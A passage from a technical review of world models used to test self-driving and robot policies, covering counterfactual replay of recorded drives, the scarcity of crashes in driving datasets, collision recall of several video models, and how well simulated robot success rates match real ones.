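The field has no shared test of stability, so it is hard to tell which remedy works best. Wang and colleagues found claims of stable video for 40 seconds or for minutes, but no agreed definition of "stable". One team might require a minimum image similarity, another a steady FVD, and a third video that people cannot tell from real footage. Few papers report whether the same inputs and random seed reproduce the same rollout. Without that information, an engineer who sees a policy's score change after an update can't tell whether the policy, the simulator or chance caused the change.

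### Replaying a recorded drive with a different action

Agents can also go missing when the model works as designed. Suppose a car emerges from a side street during a recorded drive, and engineers want to know what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. They give the world model the frames from before the car appeared, together with the new action. Nothing in those frames indicates that the car is coming, so the model may generate an empty junction.

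Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, describe this as a confusion between two questions. Let H be the history before the change, a′ the new action, F the recording of what actually followed, and w the full state of the world, including things the camera cannot see. The usual procedure samples from

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw

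which averages over every world consistent with the history. A question about this particular drive requires

p(Y | H, F, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F) dw

where the recording has ruled out the worlds in which no car emerges.

If a car emerges in 5% of similar approaches, a perfect model shows it in 5% of its videos. That frequency is right for estimating risk over all such approaches. But engineers often select a recording because something dangerous happened in it. If the new policy would have hit that car every time, it collides in only 5% of the replays and looks twenty times safer in this situation than it is.

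A real drive happens only once, so it can't show what a different action would have led to. The researchers therefore used the CARLA simulator, which can run the same scene repeatedly. The benchmark has 186 cases in three towns: 60 with a vehicle emerging from a side street, 45 with a vehicle cutting in, and 81 with the vehicle ahead braking. The researchers recorded three versions of each case: one with the original action, one with the new action and the event, and one with the new action but without the event. The ego vehicle accelerates, slows or stops, while the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. The models receive 1.5 seconds of history and generate one second of video.

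To score a video, an image-recognition network measures how similar it is to the correct version and to the version without the event. Let Δ be the first similarity minus the second, and let d be 1 minus the similarity between the two reference versions. The recovered fraction is

(Δ + d) / 2d

A score of 0 means the video matches the version without the event, 1 means it matches the correct version, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

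| Model and cases | Usual prediction | With recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, side street | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Vista, all cases | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld, side street | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DrivingWorld, all cases | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The usual predictions were closer to the version in which the event never happened. A second image-recognition network gave similar results. Both models learned from real footage, so unfamiliar simulator graphics may have lowered their scores. However, the missing information would be a problem with any graphics.

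The right-hand column shows the effect of a repair that needs no further training. Software estimates the depth of each pixel in the recording, turns the pixels into coloured 3D points, and projects them into the view the camera would have had after the new action. The world model fills in the areas the recording did not show, and a last step restores any recorded pixels the model blurred.

Most of the improvement comes from the transferred pixels. The scores reached 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld before the world model filled any gaps, and the later steps mainly made the picture cleaner. The repair therefore supports the diagnosis that information was missing, but it does not make the world model better at predicting traffic.

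Zhang and colleagues also transferred pixels from the wrong moment or the wrong drive as a check. Pixels from half a second earlier gave recovered fractions of only 0.40 and 0.41. Pixels from a different drive with a similar event gave 0.62 and 0.64, nearly as high as the correct pixels gave, although the pictures matched the true outcome much less closely. A high recovered fraction therefore shows that a similar event is present, but not that the right car is in the right place.

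The method requires a recording of the event and works only over a short period. After a second or so, other road users begin to react to what the ego vehicle does. A pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down keeps walking in the transferred pixels, as in the recording. A longer closed-loop test needs the hazard from the recording and a model of how people would respond to the car's new action.

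## Crashes missing from driving data and from imagined futures

Hazards can be copied into a simulation only if somebody recorded them. Fleets record very few crashes, so a world model trained on their logs has almost no examples of how a crash begins or what follows it.

### What the driving datasets contain

Many driving models train on the same few datasets. The model in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), for example, trained on OpenDV, nuScenes and nuPlan, the last of which has about 1,200 hours of driving from four cities.

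Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) hand-picked 1,000 20-second scenes for *nuScenes* from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They looked for interesting moments, including potentially dangerous ones such as jaywalking. The scenes therefore contain more danger than an average drive, but a model learns only about avoidance from a scene in which the driver avoids a jaywalker.

OpenDV is much larger and comes mostly from YouTube. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, collected 1,747 hours of front-view driving from 43 uploaders chosen for the length and quality of their videos. They argue that online video offers more variety than fleet data, including safety-critical scenarios. But this selection probably favours scenic tours over crash compilations.

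*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving planners built from 120 hours of nuPlan footage, scores each planned path from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. Its filter deletes every scene in which the human driver's own path scores below 0.8. Hitting another road user sets the score to zero and hitting a static object at least halves it, so the filter removes nearly any crash in the footage. The exceptions are collisions that the scoring does not count as the driver's fault, such as those that happen while the car is stationary. The filter is meant to guarantee that each scene has an acceptable solution and to discard labelling errors. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a Waymo dataset of rare situations, argues that filtering existing logs is no substitute for collecting such events.

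*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM as almost entirely free of collisions. MM-AU, by contrast, is a collection of dashcam accident videos. After quality checks, the paper takes 6,194 crash clips from it for training and 733 for validation.

### Why recorded danger nearly always ends well

Survivorship bias makes the shortage of crashes in driving logs more serious. The people who drive the recording cars resolve most conflicts in time, so dangerous encounters end badly less often in the logs than they would under the policy being tested. If a fleet's drivers avoid a crash in 995 of 1,000 dangerous encounters and the policy would avoid one in only 950, a model that reproduces the logged outcomes will show 5 crashes instead of 50.

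A world model receives the ego vehicle's action as an input, so in principle it could avoid the mistake by learning that braking prevented the crash. But the logs contain hardly any cases of a driver seeing a pedestrian step out and continuing at the same speed. Because danger and braking nearly always occur together, a model can reproduce the footage well by slowing the car whenever the scene looks dangerous, whatever action it receives.

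More driving will not quickly supply the missing crash data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that a safer automated car meets fewer dangerous situations and so collects less data about them. But records of crashes by human drivers keep accumulating.

### Three models shortly before a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured the bias on 100 MM-AU scenes in which the car with the camera was about to crash. Predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model generated 25 frames from one camera frame and the car's recorded path, with no information about where other road users would go. The researchers compared Vista and GEM with their own "neutral world model" (NWM), which they had trained on accident videos.

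They also gave the models 150 safe clips, 100 from nuScenes and 50 from MM-AU. They used the MM-AU clips to check whether the NWM had merely learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes.

| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 s before a real crash | False collisions, safe MM-AU clips | False collisions, nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
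| NWM | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

Vista and GEM generated even fewer collisions when they started earlier. The outcome is still uncertain at that point, but half a second before impact it is nearly settled. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 16% for Vista, 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 92% for the NWM, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false collision rates are much less certain, since 8% of the MM-AU clips is four videos and 2% is one.

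The researchers sorted the videos without a collision at the half-second start into four groups:

- The ego vehicle departs from the path it was given, for example by slowing or stopping.
- The vehicles move at similar speeds so that the gap never closes, or the scene freezes or degrades.
- The other road user changes speed or direction.
- The other road user vanishes.

The most common failure for both Vista and GEM was the ego vehicle leaving its path. Together with matched speeds and frozen scenes, it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. This fits the explanation that the models have learned to slow the car in response to danger, not in response to the action. Testers could therefore catch many of these failures by checking whether the generated car follows its path.

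People watched each video and decided whether it contained a collision. They saw the videos in random order and did not know which model had produced each one, which guards against favouritism. But a light contact is hard to judge in a small, blurred picture, and the paper does not report how often different labellers would agree.

The comparison favours the NWM because its training data included other dashcam accident videos from MM-AU, and because Vista and GEM are old for a study of November 2026. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) introduced its model almost two years earlier, and Vista also dates from 2024. The low scores therefore show that these two models have the fault, but not how common it is among current models.

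The recorded path may have partly revealed the crash. The NWM receives the path as four positions, 5, 10, 15 and 20 frames after the start. When a prediction begins half a second before impact, most of those positions come after the impact, so they may already show the car stopping abruptly or veering off. A policy under test would supply the path it intended to drive, which would not show the effects of a crash. All three models received the same recorded path, so this does not explain why only the NWM did well, but the NWM's recall could be lower in a real test.

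The safe clips were also easy. The researchers took the MM-AU ones from early in the videos, before anything abnormal began, so they show ordinary driving and not near misses. A single frame does not show how fast another car is moving, and a frame from before a near miss can look almost the same as one from before a crash. The study did not measure the false collision rate on near misses, which could be well above 8%.

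Finally, each model generated only one video per start. Sampling several videos from each start would show whether the NWM gives a crash a reasonable probability when the outcome is uncertain, or generates one whenever two vehicles are close.

### Training on accident videos

The NWM is built on Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers adapted the whole network to driving footage, then froze it and trained an added branch that takes the ego vehicle's path and, optionally, boxes marking where the other agents will be.

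The training set combined 7,700 nuScenes clips with the 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 clips of ordinary driving from MM-AU. Because turns were scarce, the researchers repeated every clip of a turn five times. Crashes made up 41% of the final samples.

That share is far above any realistic crash rate, which could cause false collisions. If 1% of real encounters end in a crash, the odds of a crash in the training mix are about 69 times the real odds. A model that learned the endings in exactly those proportions would generate a crash in about 6% of its videos of an encounter with a real crash probability of 0.1%. The NWM's low false collision rate on nuScenes shows that it does not generate crashes everywhere, but the effect could still be strong in ambiguous scenes.

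Accident footage has other weaknesses as training data. People usually keep a dashcam recording because something happened, so a model can't learn from the collection how often similar situations end safely. MM-AU also has no sensor record of how the car moved. The researchers had to estimate the car's path from the video, using software for camera calibration, depth and tracking, and errors in those estimates weaken the link between action and outcome.

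The second change concerns the training loss, which normally gives every part of the picture equal weight. In the second stage of training, the researchers gave more weight to the areas inside the agents' boxes:

loss = λ Σᵢ (1 + q·aᵢ)(ẑᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here z is the correct latent, ẑ is the model's estimate, and λ is a factor that depends on the noise level. The value aᵢ is high where a box affects the latent at position i, and q is 1 for frames where the model receives the boxes and 0 otherwise. Every position has a weight of at least 1, so errors in the background still count.

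As the paper describes it, the extra weight is small. The researchers scale the a values so that their squares add up to 1 over a clip, which has 64,000 positions in each latent channel. If boxes cover 5% of those positions evenly, each position inside a box has a weight of about 1.02. Smaller agents receive more weight per position, which may be why the change helped pedestrians more than vehicles in a test of how closely agents followed their boxes.

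The study does not report collision recall for a version without the new loss, or for one without accident videos. The extra weight applies only when the model receives boxes, and the recall test supplied none, so the accident videos are the more likely cause of the high recall. Training the same network on nuScenes alone would show whether they are.

Boxes also let engineers specify a hazard instead of waiting for the model to predict one. In 158 nuScenes scenes with altered traffic, vehicles in the video moved sideways about 96% as far as the researchers had specified, and pedestrians about 84% as far. The shortfall for pedestrians could turn an intended collision into a near miss. Human crash records could supply the movements for engineers to specify. Lu and colleagues use these records to generate risky behaviour for other road users, but they produce paths on a map, not video.

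### Choosing between two plans

The researchers next tested whether the NWM could help a car choose a plan. Two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed a plan for the same 200 NAVSIM scenes. The researchers had selected scenes in which one plan scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, and each planner had the better plan in half of them. Either planner alone would therefore average between 0.45 and 0.6.

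For each plan, the world model generated four seconds of video. Software detected the other road users, estimated their distance from the ego vehicle and combined safety, progress and comfort into a reward. Choosing the plan with the higher reward gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the NWM, while always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959. These averages imply that Vista led to the better plan in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes, and the NWM in 77% to 82%.

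In one respect, this result supports the NWM more strongly than the accident scenes do, because the paths came from planners and contained no trace of a crash. But a plan can also fail in NAVSIM by leaving the road, which the reward does not check, so some of the remaining errors may come from the reward and not from the video.

The field test used a research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, people pulled the dummy across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle, while a safety operator drove. Afterwards, the researchers took five frames per trial from before the crossing and five from when the driver was responding to it. For each frame, they used the world model to help choose between continuing and braking, and counted the driver's behaviour as correct.

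| Stage | Vista | NWM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crossed (continuing is correct) | 100% | 90% |
| During the response (braking is correct) | 30% | 100% |

Vista usually chose to keep driving towards the dummy. In one example, the dummy stayed at about the same distance from the van in Vista's video, so no conflict developed. The NWM's three mistakes were all braking at the last frame before the dummy moved. It did this in half of the six trials, which suggests that it may predict danger too often when the outcome is unclear. Braking early is the safer mistake for a car, but a test simulator with the same tendency would make a policy look more dangerous than it is.

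The 60 frames come from only six runs, and frames from one run resemble each other, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The van drove at only about 2 to 4 metres per second. It never used the NWM's output to drive, because generating one clip takes about 23 seconds.

### What the error rates would do to a safety test

The formula derived earlier, m = p·r + (1 − p)·f, gives the collision rate m that a simulator would report if the true rate is p, its collision recall is r and its false collision rate is f. The table uses the recall at the half-second start and the false collision rates on the safe MM-AU clips.

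| True collision rate | Vista reports | GEM reports | NWM reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 8.8% |

These figures are illustrative, because both error rates come from selected clips and no policy was driving. They show that raising recall alone does not make the estimated collision rate accurate. At a true rate of 10%, Vista's estimate is just over a quarter of the true rate, while the NWM's is more than 50% too high. At 1%, all three models overestimate the rate, the NWM by the most. With these error rates, Vista makes a policy look too safe only when the true rate is above about 2.2%, while the NWM makes a policy look too dangerous at any true rate below 36%.

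Four false collisions in 50 clips are compatible with a false collision rate of about 3% to 19%. If the true collision rate were 1%, the NWM's estimate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 20%. With a false collision rate of 1%, the highest of any model on nuScenes, its estimate would be 1.9%.

The NWM would still be much better for comparing policies. If one policy crashes in 1% of encounters and another in 2%, Vista's reported rates differ by 0.07 percentage points, while the NWM's differ by 0.78. Even with the extra noise from false collisions, a tester would need about a thirtieth as many runs with the NWM as with Vista to detect the difference. This assumes that each model's recall and false collision rate are the same for both policies, which a tester would have to check.

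### Simulated bad driving

Accident videos are limited to what happened to be filmed, but a conventional simulator can produce driving mistakes on demand and record exactly which action caused them. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on 4 million OpenDV clips, 85,000 NAVSIM clips and 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator.

About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving. In these, a competent policy drives for one second, then a deliberately bad one drives for four. The bad policy may turn sharply, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead. ReSim always receives the ego path for these clips, because the swerve cannot be predicted from the earlier frames. The path links the bad outcome to the action that caused it, a link missing from the routine logs. During training on NAVSIM, by contrast, the developers withheld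 the path half of the time.

The simulated clips improved control even in ordinary traffic. On Waymo footage that ReSim had not trained on, its error in following a recorded path was 0.86 with the CARLA clips and 1.18 without them, while Vista's was 1.89. Real footage scored 0.58, so some of the error comes from the measurement. Fifteen people compared ReSim with Vista and the version without simulated clips, and most often chose ReSim as the most realistic and the best at following unsafe paths.

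Yang and colleagues also used ReSim to choose between two planners in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. A second network, trained in CARLA to predict penalties for collisions and other faults, scored the generated videos. On a scale from 0 to 100, the planners averaged 47.7 and 47.2 on their own. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 74.1, compared with 69.7 for the version without simulated clips. The difference equals about 14 more correct choices. Averaging the two planners' outputs, without a world model, gave 66.8.

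ReSim's tests do not measure how often it reproduces a real crash or invents a false one, so its results cannot go into the formula. Its hazardous clips also come from mistakes by the ego vehicle, so they can teach a model what happens when the car fails to brake but are less likely to teach it that another driver may run a red light. Yang and colleagues show that the car still sometimes passes through a roadside barrier in ReSim, and that the model has trouble keeping hidden objects consistent.

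*SAFER* (2026) uses simulated failures to train a model that predicts compact states instead of video. Agents in simulation keep driving after a mistake until its consequences have occurred, and an expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken. The model also estimates collision risk, and *SAFER* reports that these estimates predicted collisions in recorded driving without false alarms. Its closed-loop tests took place in the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive, so they do not show how well the approach works on real roads.

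### Events learned from internet video

Some developers expect broad pretraining to reduce the need for special crash data. Waymo argues that most driving simulators are trained only on their company's own road data, whereas Genie 3 was trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos, so the Waymo World Model can generate situations that the fleet never observed. This is plausible because the internet contains far more crashes, floods and strange vehicles than any fleet will encounter, and a model might combine what it has learned about them with ordinary streets.

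The published evidence consists of demonstrations, including a reckless driver leaving the road and a vehicle ahead driving into tree branches. These show that the model can generate some dangerous events when engineers ask for them, but Waymo reports no collision recall or false collision rate. Prompting the model for a tornado also does not test whether it can predict, unprompted, that a car will pull out.

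The results for Vista and GEM count against relying on pretraining alone. Both build on Stable Video Diffusion, which was trained on a broad collection of video, yet they missed about nine in ten imminent crashes. The NWM also builds on it and missed 14%. Later training on routine driving may override whatever the general model learned about crashes. But Genie 3 is much newer and more capable than Stable Video Diffusion, which dates from 2023, so the same failure may not occur with it.

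Researchers could test this by running the 100 accident scenes through a broadly pretrained model before and after it trains on fleet logs. If recall falls, the logs are introducing the bias. If recall is already low before that training, the pretraining did not supply the knowledge.

One use that Waymo describes is testing whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. A model with survivorship bias would tend to show that it could, because the model would slow the other car or make it vanish. Waymo's engineers can avoid part of this problem by specifying how other road users behave, but then they have to decide what the other driver would have done.

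## Robot trials compared with their simulated counterparts

A robot arm can fail at a task hundreds of times without much harm, so researchers can run the same policy on a real robot and in a world model and compare the success rates. Doing the same with car crashes would be far too dangerous. Some teams replace the real robot with a physics simulator, which is cheaper but gives weaker evidence about the real world.

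### Measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the success rate of policy i in the reference trials, Sᵢ its success rate in the world model, and N the number of policies. Two measures describe how far the rates are from the truth:

success-rate error = (1/N) Σ |Sᵢ − Rᵢ|

bias = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

A positive bias means the world model overestimates success rates. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the bias but not in the success-rate error.

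Other measures describe whether the world model tells good policies from bad ones. With R̄ and S̄ as the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, wherever that line runs. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. It treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between two very different ones. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) corrects for this by weighting each mistake by the real difference between the policies:

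MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · v(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is 1 if the world model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking has an MMRV of zero.

An invented example with two simulators, P and Q, shows how the measures can disagree.

| Policy | Real success | Simulator P | Simulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% | 61% |
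| 4 | 70% | 75% | 59% |

Simulator P has perfect Pearson and rank correlations and an MMRV of zero, but every success rate it predicts is too high, by 20 points on average. A developer who relied on it and required 60% success before release would approve policy 3, which fails half the time in real trials. Simulator Q has a success-rate error of 5.5 points and no bias, but it puts the two best policies in the wrong order. Its rank correlation is 0.8 and its MMRV is 10 points.

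Correlations also depend on which policies and tasks the researchers include. A high correlation is easier to reach when some policies are very weak and others very strong. Many studies treat each combination of policy and task as a separate point, so a world model that predicts only which tasks are hard can score well without distinguishing between the policies.

### Comparisons with real robots

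*GigaWorld-1* compared success rates on a real robot with those in several world models on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding a paper box and pouring fries into a takeaway box. It scored 12 separate steps, such as grasping the banana and placing it. The three rival models, which came from a public competition, often overestimated success, two of them with particular confidence. The GigaWorld-1 model's rates were closer to the real ones. The paper still lists optimism about contact-sensitive failures as a problem to solve.

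These gaps appear only in charts, without an average error. The reported 14.9% improvement over a leading general video model refers to an average of six measures of the generated video, not to the accuracy of the success rates.

The competition also made it possible to test whether models with better video scores predict outcomes better, which most plausibility benchmarks do not test. More than 100 teams took part, and people rated long closed-loop runs from their models on a scale from 0 to 3. A run received 2 or 3 if it ended as the real one had, and 0 or 1 if it did not, with the higher score in each pair given for clean video. Across the entries, a measure of whether objects keep their appearance correlated with these ratings at 0.88. A measure of background stability correlated at −0.45, because a model can keep the background stable by generating a still picture that ignores the robot's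 actions. A VLM judge's rating of contact, force and friction correlated at −0.11, so it was useless for choosing a simulator. The positive correlations probably overstate the value of good-looking video, since the raters' scale rewards it.

Wang and colleagues ran three policies on four tasks, both on real robots and in their world model, ProWorld. Across the 12 combinations of policy and task, the real and simulated results had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.94. For two other world models tested on the same combinations, these correlations were 0.67 and 0.54 (Cosmos 3 Nano) and 0.33 and 0.26 (Ctrl-World). The researchers had first fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the same robots and tasks, so the result does not show how well it would predict success on a task with no real data.

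The largest comparison is by Jeon and colleagues, who used starting images from RoboArena, a real-world benchmark covering many tasks and places. They ran eight policies in their RoboWorld system, producing 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each in about 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. The average scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989. The rank correlation was 0.970, roughly what would result if two neighbouring policies swapped places in the ranking. Each data point is one policy's average over about 500 runs, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result as they might with ProWorld.

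This is strong evidence that a world model can rank robot policies, but much weaker evidence about their absolute success rates. The VLM judge gave points for partial progress, so a high average score could come from many half-finished tasks.

Simulated success rates can be too low as well as too high. They were lower than the real rates in the Gemini Robotics Team's tests, and the balance between false failures and false successes differs from model to model.

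### Comparisons with physics simulators

A physics simulator makes it easy to repeat trials, but it only approximates friction and contact, so a world model whose predictions match the simulator's may contain the same errors.

Liu and colleagues used the LIBERO simulator as their reference and corrected their world model with a method called Physical Dynamics Alignment. The corrected model agreed better with the simulator for every type of policy they tested. For π0.5, a widely used robot policy, the Pearson correlation across tasks and training stages rose from 0.53 to 0.91. For its predecessor, π0, it rose from 0.82 to 0.96. One training stage of π0 turned on a stove in 42% of simulator runs. The uncorrected model estimated 58% and the corrected one 50%, so the correction halved the overestimate.

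The table extends the earlier bowl-position test to a second task and to the corrected model, again with 25 runs per figure.

| Task and starting position of the bowl | Physics simulator | World model before correction | World model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| First task, unfamiliar | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Second task, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
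| Second task, unfamiliar | 68% | 88% | 76% |

Before the correction, the average error was 12 points at familiar positions and 28 at unfamiliar ones. Afterwards it was 6 points at both. Each run is worth 4 points, so the remaining errors amount to one or two runs. In the real-robot trials described earlier, Liu and colleagues did not compare simulated success rates with real ones.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another simulator, RoboTwin. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block between hands and placing a pair of shoes. Each task had an easy version and a hard one with unfamiliar surface textures. Each of the 24 combinations of policy, task and version had 10 runs. The researchers recorded each policy's actions in the simulator and fed them into two world models. People then judged the videos without knowing which model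 had made them.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Real successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Success-rate error | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Bias | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Pearson correlation | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |

In this table, "real" means the outcome in RoboTwin. DreamTrue's bias is almost zero because its 12 false successes nearly cancel its 11 false failures. It still predicted the wrong outcome for about one run in ten, and its success rate for a typical condition was off by 7 points. Ctrl-World's errors were more one-sided. Its fitted line gives a success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds and about 100% for one that always does, so it inflates the success rates of weak policies most.

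The task was probably easier for DreamTrue because its training data included RoboTwin recordings and because the test replayed actions, which kept the policy from reacting to the generated video. In a closed-loop test, a false lift would also change what the policy does next.

### How a missed grasp turns into a lift

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. When a gripper closes near a banana in these recordings and the arm rises, the banana nearly always rises too. A miss of a few millimetres looks almost the same as a successful grasp, so a model trained on few misses tends to show the banana being lifted anyway. Crashes disappear from generated driving videos for a similar reason.

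Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that sees the object rise after a failed grasp may start carrying it to its destination, because the camera images suggest that the grasp worked. In a real trial, the object would still be on the table, and the robot might try again or stop. Every frame after the false lift can look correct, and the run is counted as a success even though the grasp failed.

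A world model that responds only weakly to the robot's commands can generate a typical demonstration whatever the policy does. *GigaWorld-1* tested several ways of feeding commands into the same video model and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The score was 0.158 without commands and only 0.162 when they were supplied through the attention mechanism, which video models also use for text prompts. Drawing the planned arm positions as an image aligned with the video raised the score to 0.353.

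Some simulators also report that the robot's arm has reached the commanded position, even if an obstacle would have stopped it. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having ProWorld predict the joint positions it returns to the policy, which can then detect when a movement has fallen short.

Current models differ greatly in how often they get contact wrong. Li and colleagues altered the arm movements in recorded scenes to create 160 new cases, many of which should end in a missed or poor grasp. Human raters found faults in the interaction between robot and object in 54% of the videos from Genie Envisioner, 48% from EnerVerse-AC, 16% from DreamDojo and 7.5% from GE-Sim 2.0. Some faults, such as an object moving without being held, can produce a false success.

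### Errors by the judge

Even when a video is correct, the judge can mistake a failure for a success. Liu and colleagues trained a video classifier to judge task success and checked it on 500 simulator videos with known outcomes. It labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes and 8 of the 276 successes as failures, which raised the measured success rate from 55.2% to 58.4%.

The effect on weak policies is larger than that average of 3.2 points. If the classifier kept the same error rates, it would report about 19% success for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, and about 88% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The classifier can therefore inflate the scores of weak policies and narrow the gap between weak and strong ones, even when the world model makes no mistakes.

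The classifier probably does worse on generated video, where objects may be blurred or distorted. To check, Liu and colleagues took actions from runs in the world models and replayed them in the simulator. They measured agreement between the classifier's labels and the simulator's with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising successes and failures and is 100% when every label matches. For the initial policy, agreement was 63% with the uncorrected model and 70% with the corrected one. These figures reflect errors in both the classifier and the world model.

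A larger judge still has this problem. On more than 5,000 videos, the fine-tuned VLM judge in *GigaWorld-1* gave the same mark as human raters 87.8% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The paper describes this agreement as nearly perfect, but about one video in eight received a different mark. The difference was nearly always a single step on the four-step scale, but a step from 1 to 2 changes the judged outcome from wrong to right.

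Jeon and colleagues give partial credit to protect policies from errors in the world model, but this has a different weakness. When an object vanishes from the gripper, the judge has to decide whether the policy or the model caused the failure, without knowing how the attempt would have ended. If objects vanish mostly during difficult contact, the policy gets credit for the easier steps without being tested on the difficult ones.

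### Training on failed attempts

The most direct remedy is to train the model on more failures. Wang and colleagues generated failures in a physics simulator by replaying successful recordings with the arm shifted slightly before the gripper closed, then simulating what happened to the object. They kept a run as a missed grasp if the object rose less than a set threshold of at most 5 centimetres. These failures made up 10% of the examples in the final fine-tuning.

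For the 12 combinations in the real-robot comparison, the straight-line fit to ProWorld's estimates was 0.76x + 18.41 without the simulated failures and 0.82x + 10.53 with them, where x is the real success rate in percent.

| Real success rate | Estimate without failure data | Estimate with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

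The failure data reduced the overestimate of weak policies' success rates by roughly 7 or 8 percentage points, but made the estimate for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time slightly too low. The ranking of policies barely changed. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.95 and the rank correlation from 0.91 to 0.94, but with only 12 data points, these differences could easily be due to chance. The correlations alone therefore don't show most of the benefit.

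Li and colleagues tried to improve their world model without recording new failures. They altered the arm's path in existing recordings and had the world model generate video of the result. No real video of the altered actions exists, so they trained a vision-language model to spot visible faults, using human labels on tens of thousands of generated videos. They then used reinforcement learning to steer the world model away from such faults. On the 160 altered cases, interaction faults fell from 48% of videos to 6%, and faults in the objects themselves fell from 32% to 3%.

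Those figures come from human raters who did not know which model had made each video, so the improvement in visible physics is convincing. The effect on success-rate error is less clear, because the drop from 12.92 to 7.08 points compares DreamTrue with a different model, Ctrl-World, and the researchers give no figure for DreamTrue before this training. The fault detector also receives only the video, not the action the robot was supposed to carry out. If the model moves the banana into the gripper before the lift, the grasp may look sound even though the commanded movement would have missed.

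Liu and colleagues' correction, Physical Dynamics Alignment, also uses the action. They recorded the policy's successful and failed attempts. The world model generates several seconds of video from each recording's starting image and actions. A second network, the critic, learns to tell these videos from the recordings, and the world model learns to reduce the difference. The critic compares features from V-JEPA 2, the network discussed earlier, because these reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks.

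Testing with some parts removed shows how much each contributes. The probability that a successful series of actions scored higher than a failed one was 0.712 for the original model, 0.791 after training on the policy's attempts and the model's own output, and 0.849 with the critic added. More than half of this gain came without the critic, but the average error in the target object's position fell from 8.1 to 5.5 pixels mostly because of the critic.

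Of the three remedies, this one has the best evidence for improving both rankings and absolute rates, but that evidence comes only from comparisons with a physics simulator. The simulated failures in ProWorld have the best evidence from real robots, where they mainly improved the absolute rates of weak policies.

### Harm to people

The five studies measure how well robots complete tasks, and none shows that a world model can predict whether a robot will hurt someone. If the arm struck a person's hand and then put the banana in the basket, the run would still count as a success. *GigaWorld-1* lists safety-critical autonomy among the areas its benchmark does not fully cover.

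The failure data are also too narrow to fill this gap. ProWorld's simulated failures are missed grasps, and only the target object responds to forces in those runs. A neighbouring cup stays upright when the arm hits it, so the data include no examples of the damage a stray movement can do. DreamTrue's fault labels cover the robot, the objects and the contact between them, but have no category for contact with a person.

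Researchers could run the same policy on a real arm near a dummy fitted with force sensors and in a world model, then compare how often and how hard the arm hits the dummy. They would need many more runs than the studies here used. The DreamTrue comparison, for example, used 240. If the arm hits the dummy in one run out of a thousand, a test of that size has only about a 21% chance of including a single hit.

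## Estimating crash rates from rare simulated events

Serious crashes are much rarer than one in a thousand runs, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of simulation. Let p be the probability of a crash in one run. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, makes N independent runs in ordinary traffic and reports the share that end in a crash. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the typical size of its error as a share of p:

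relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

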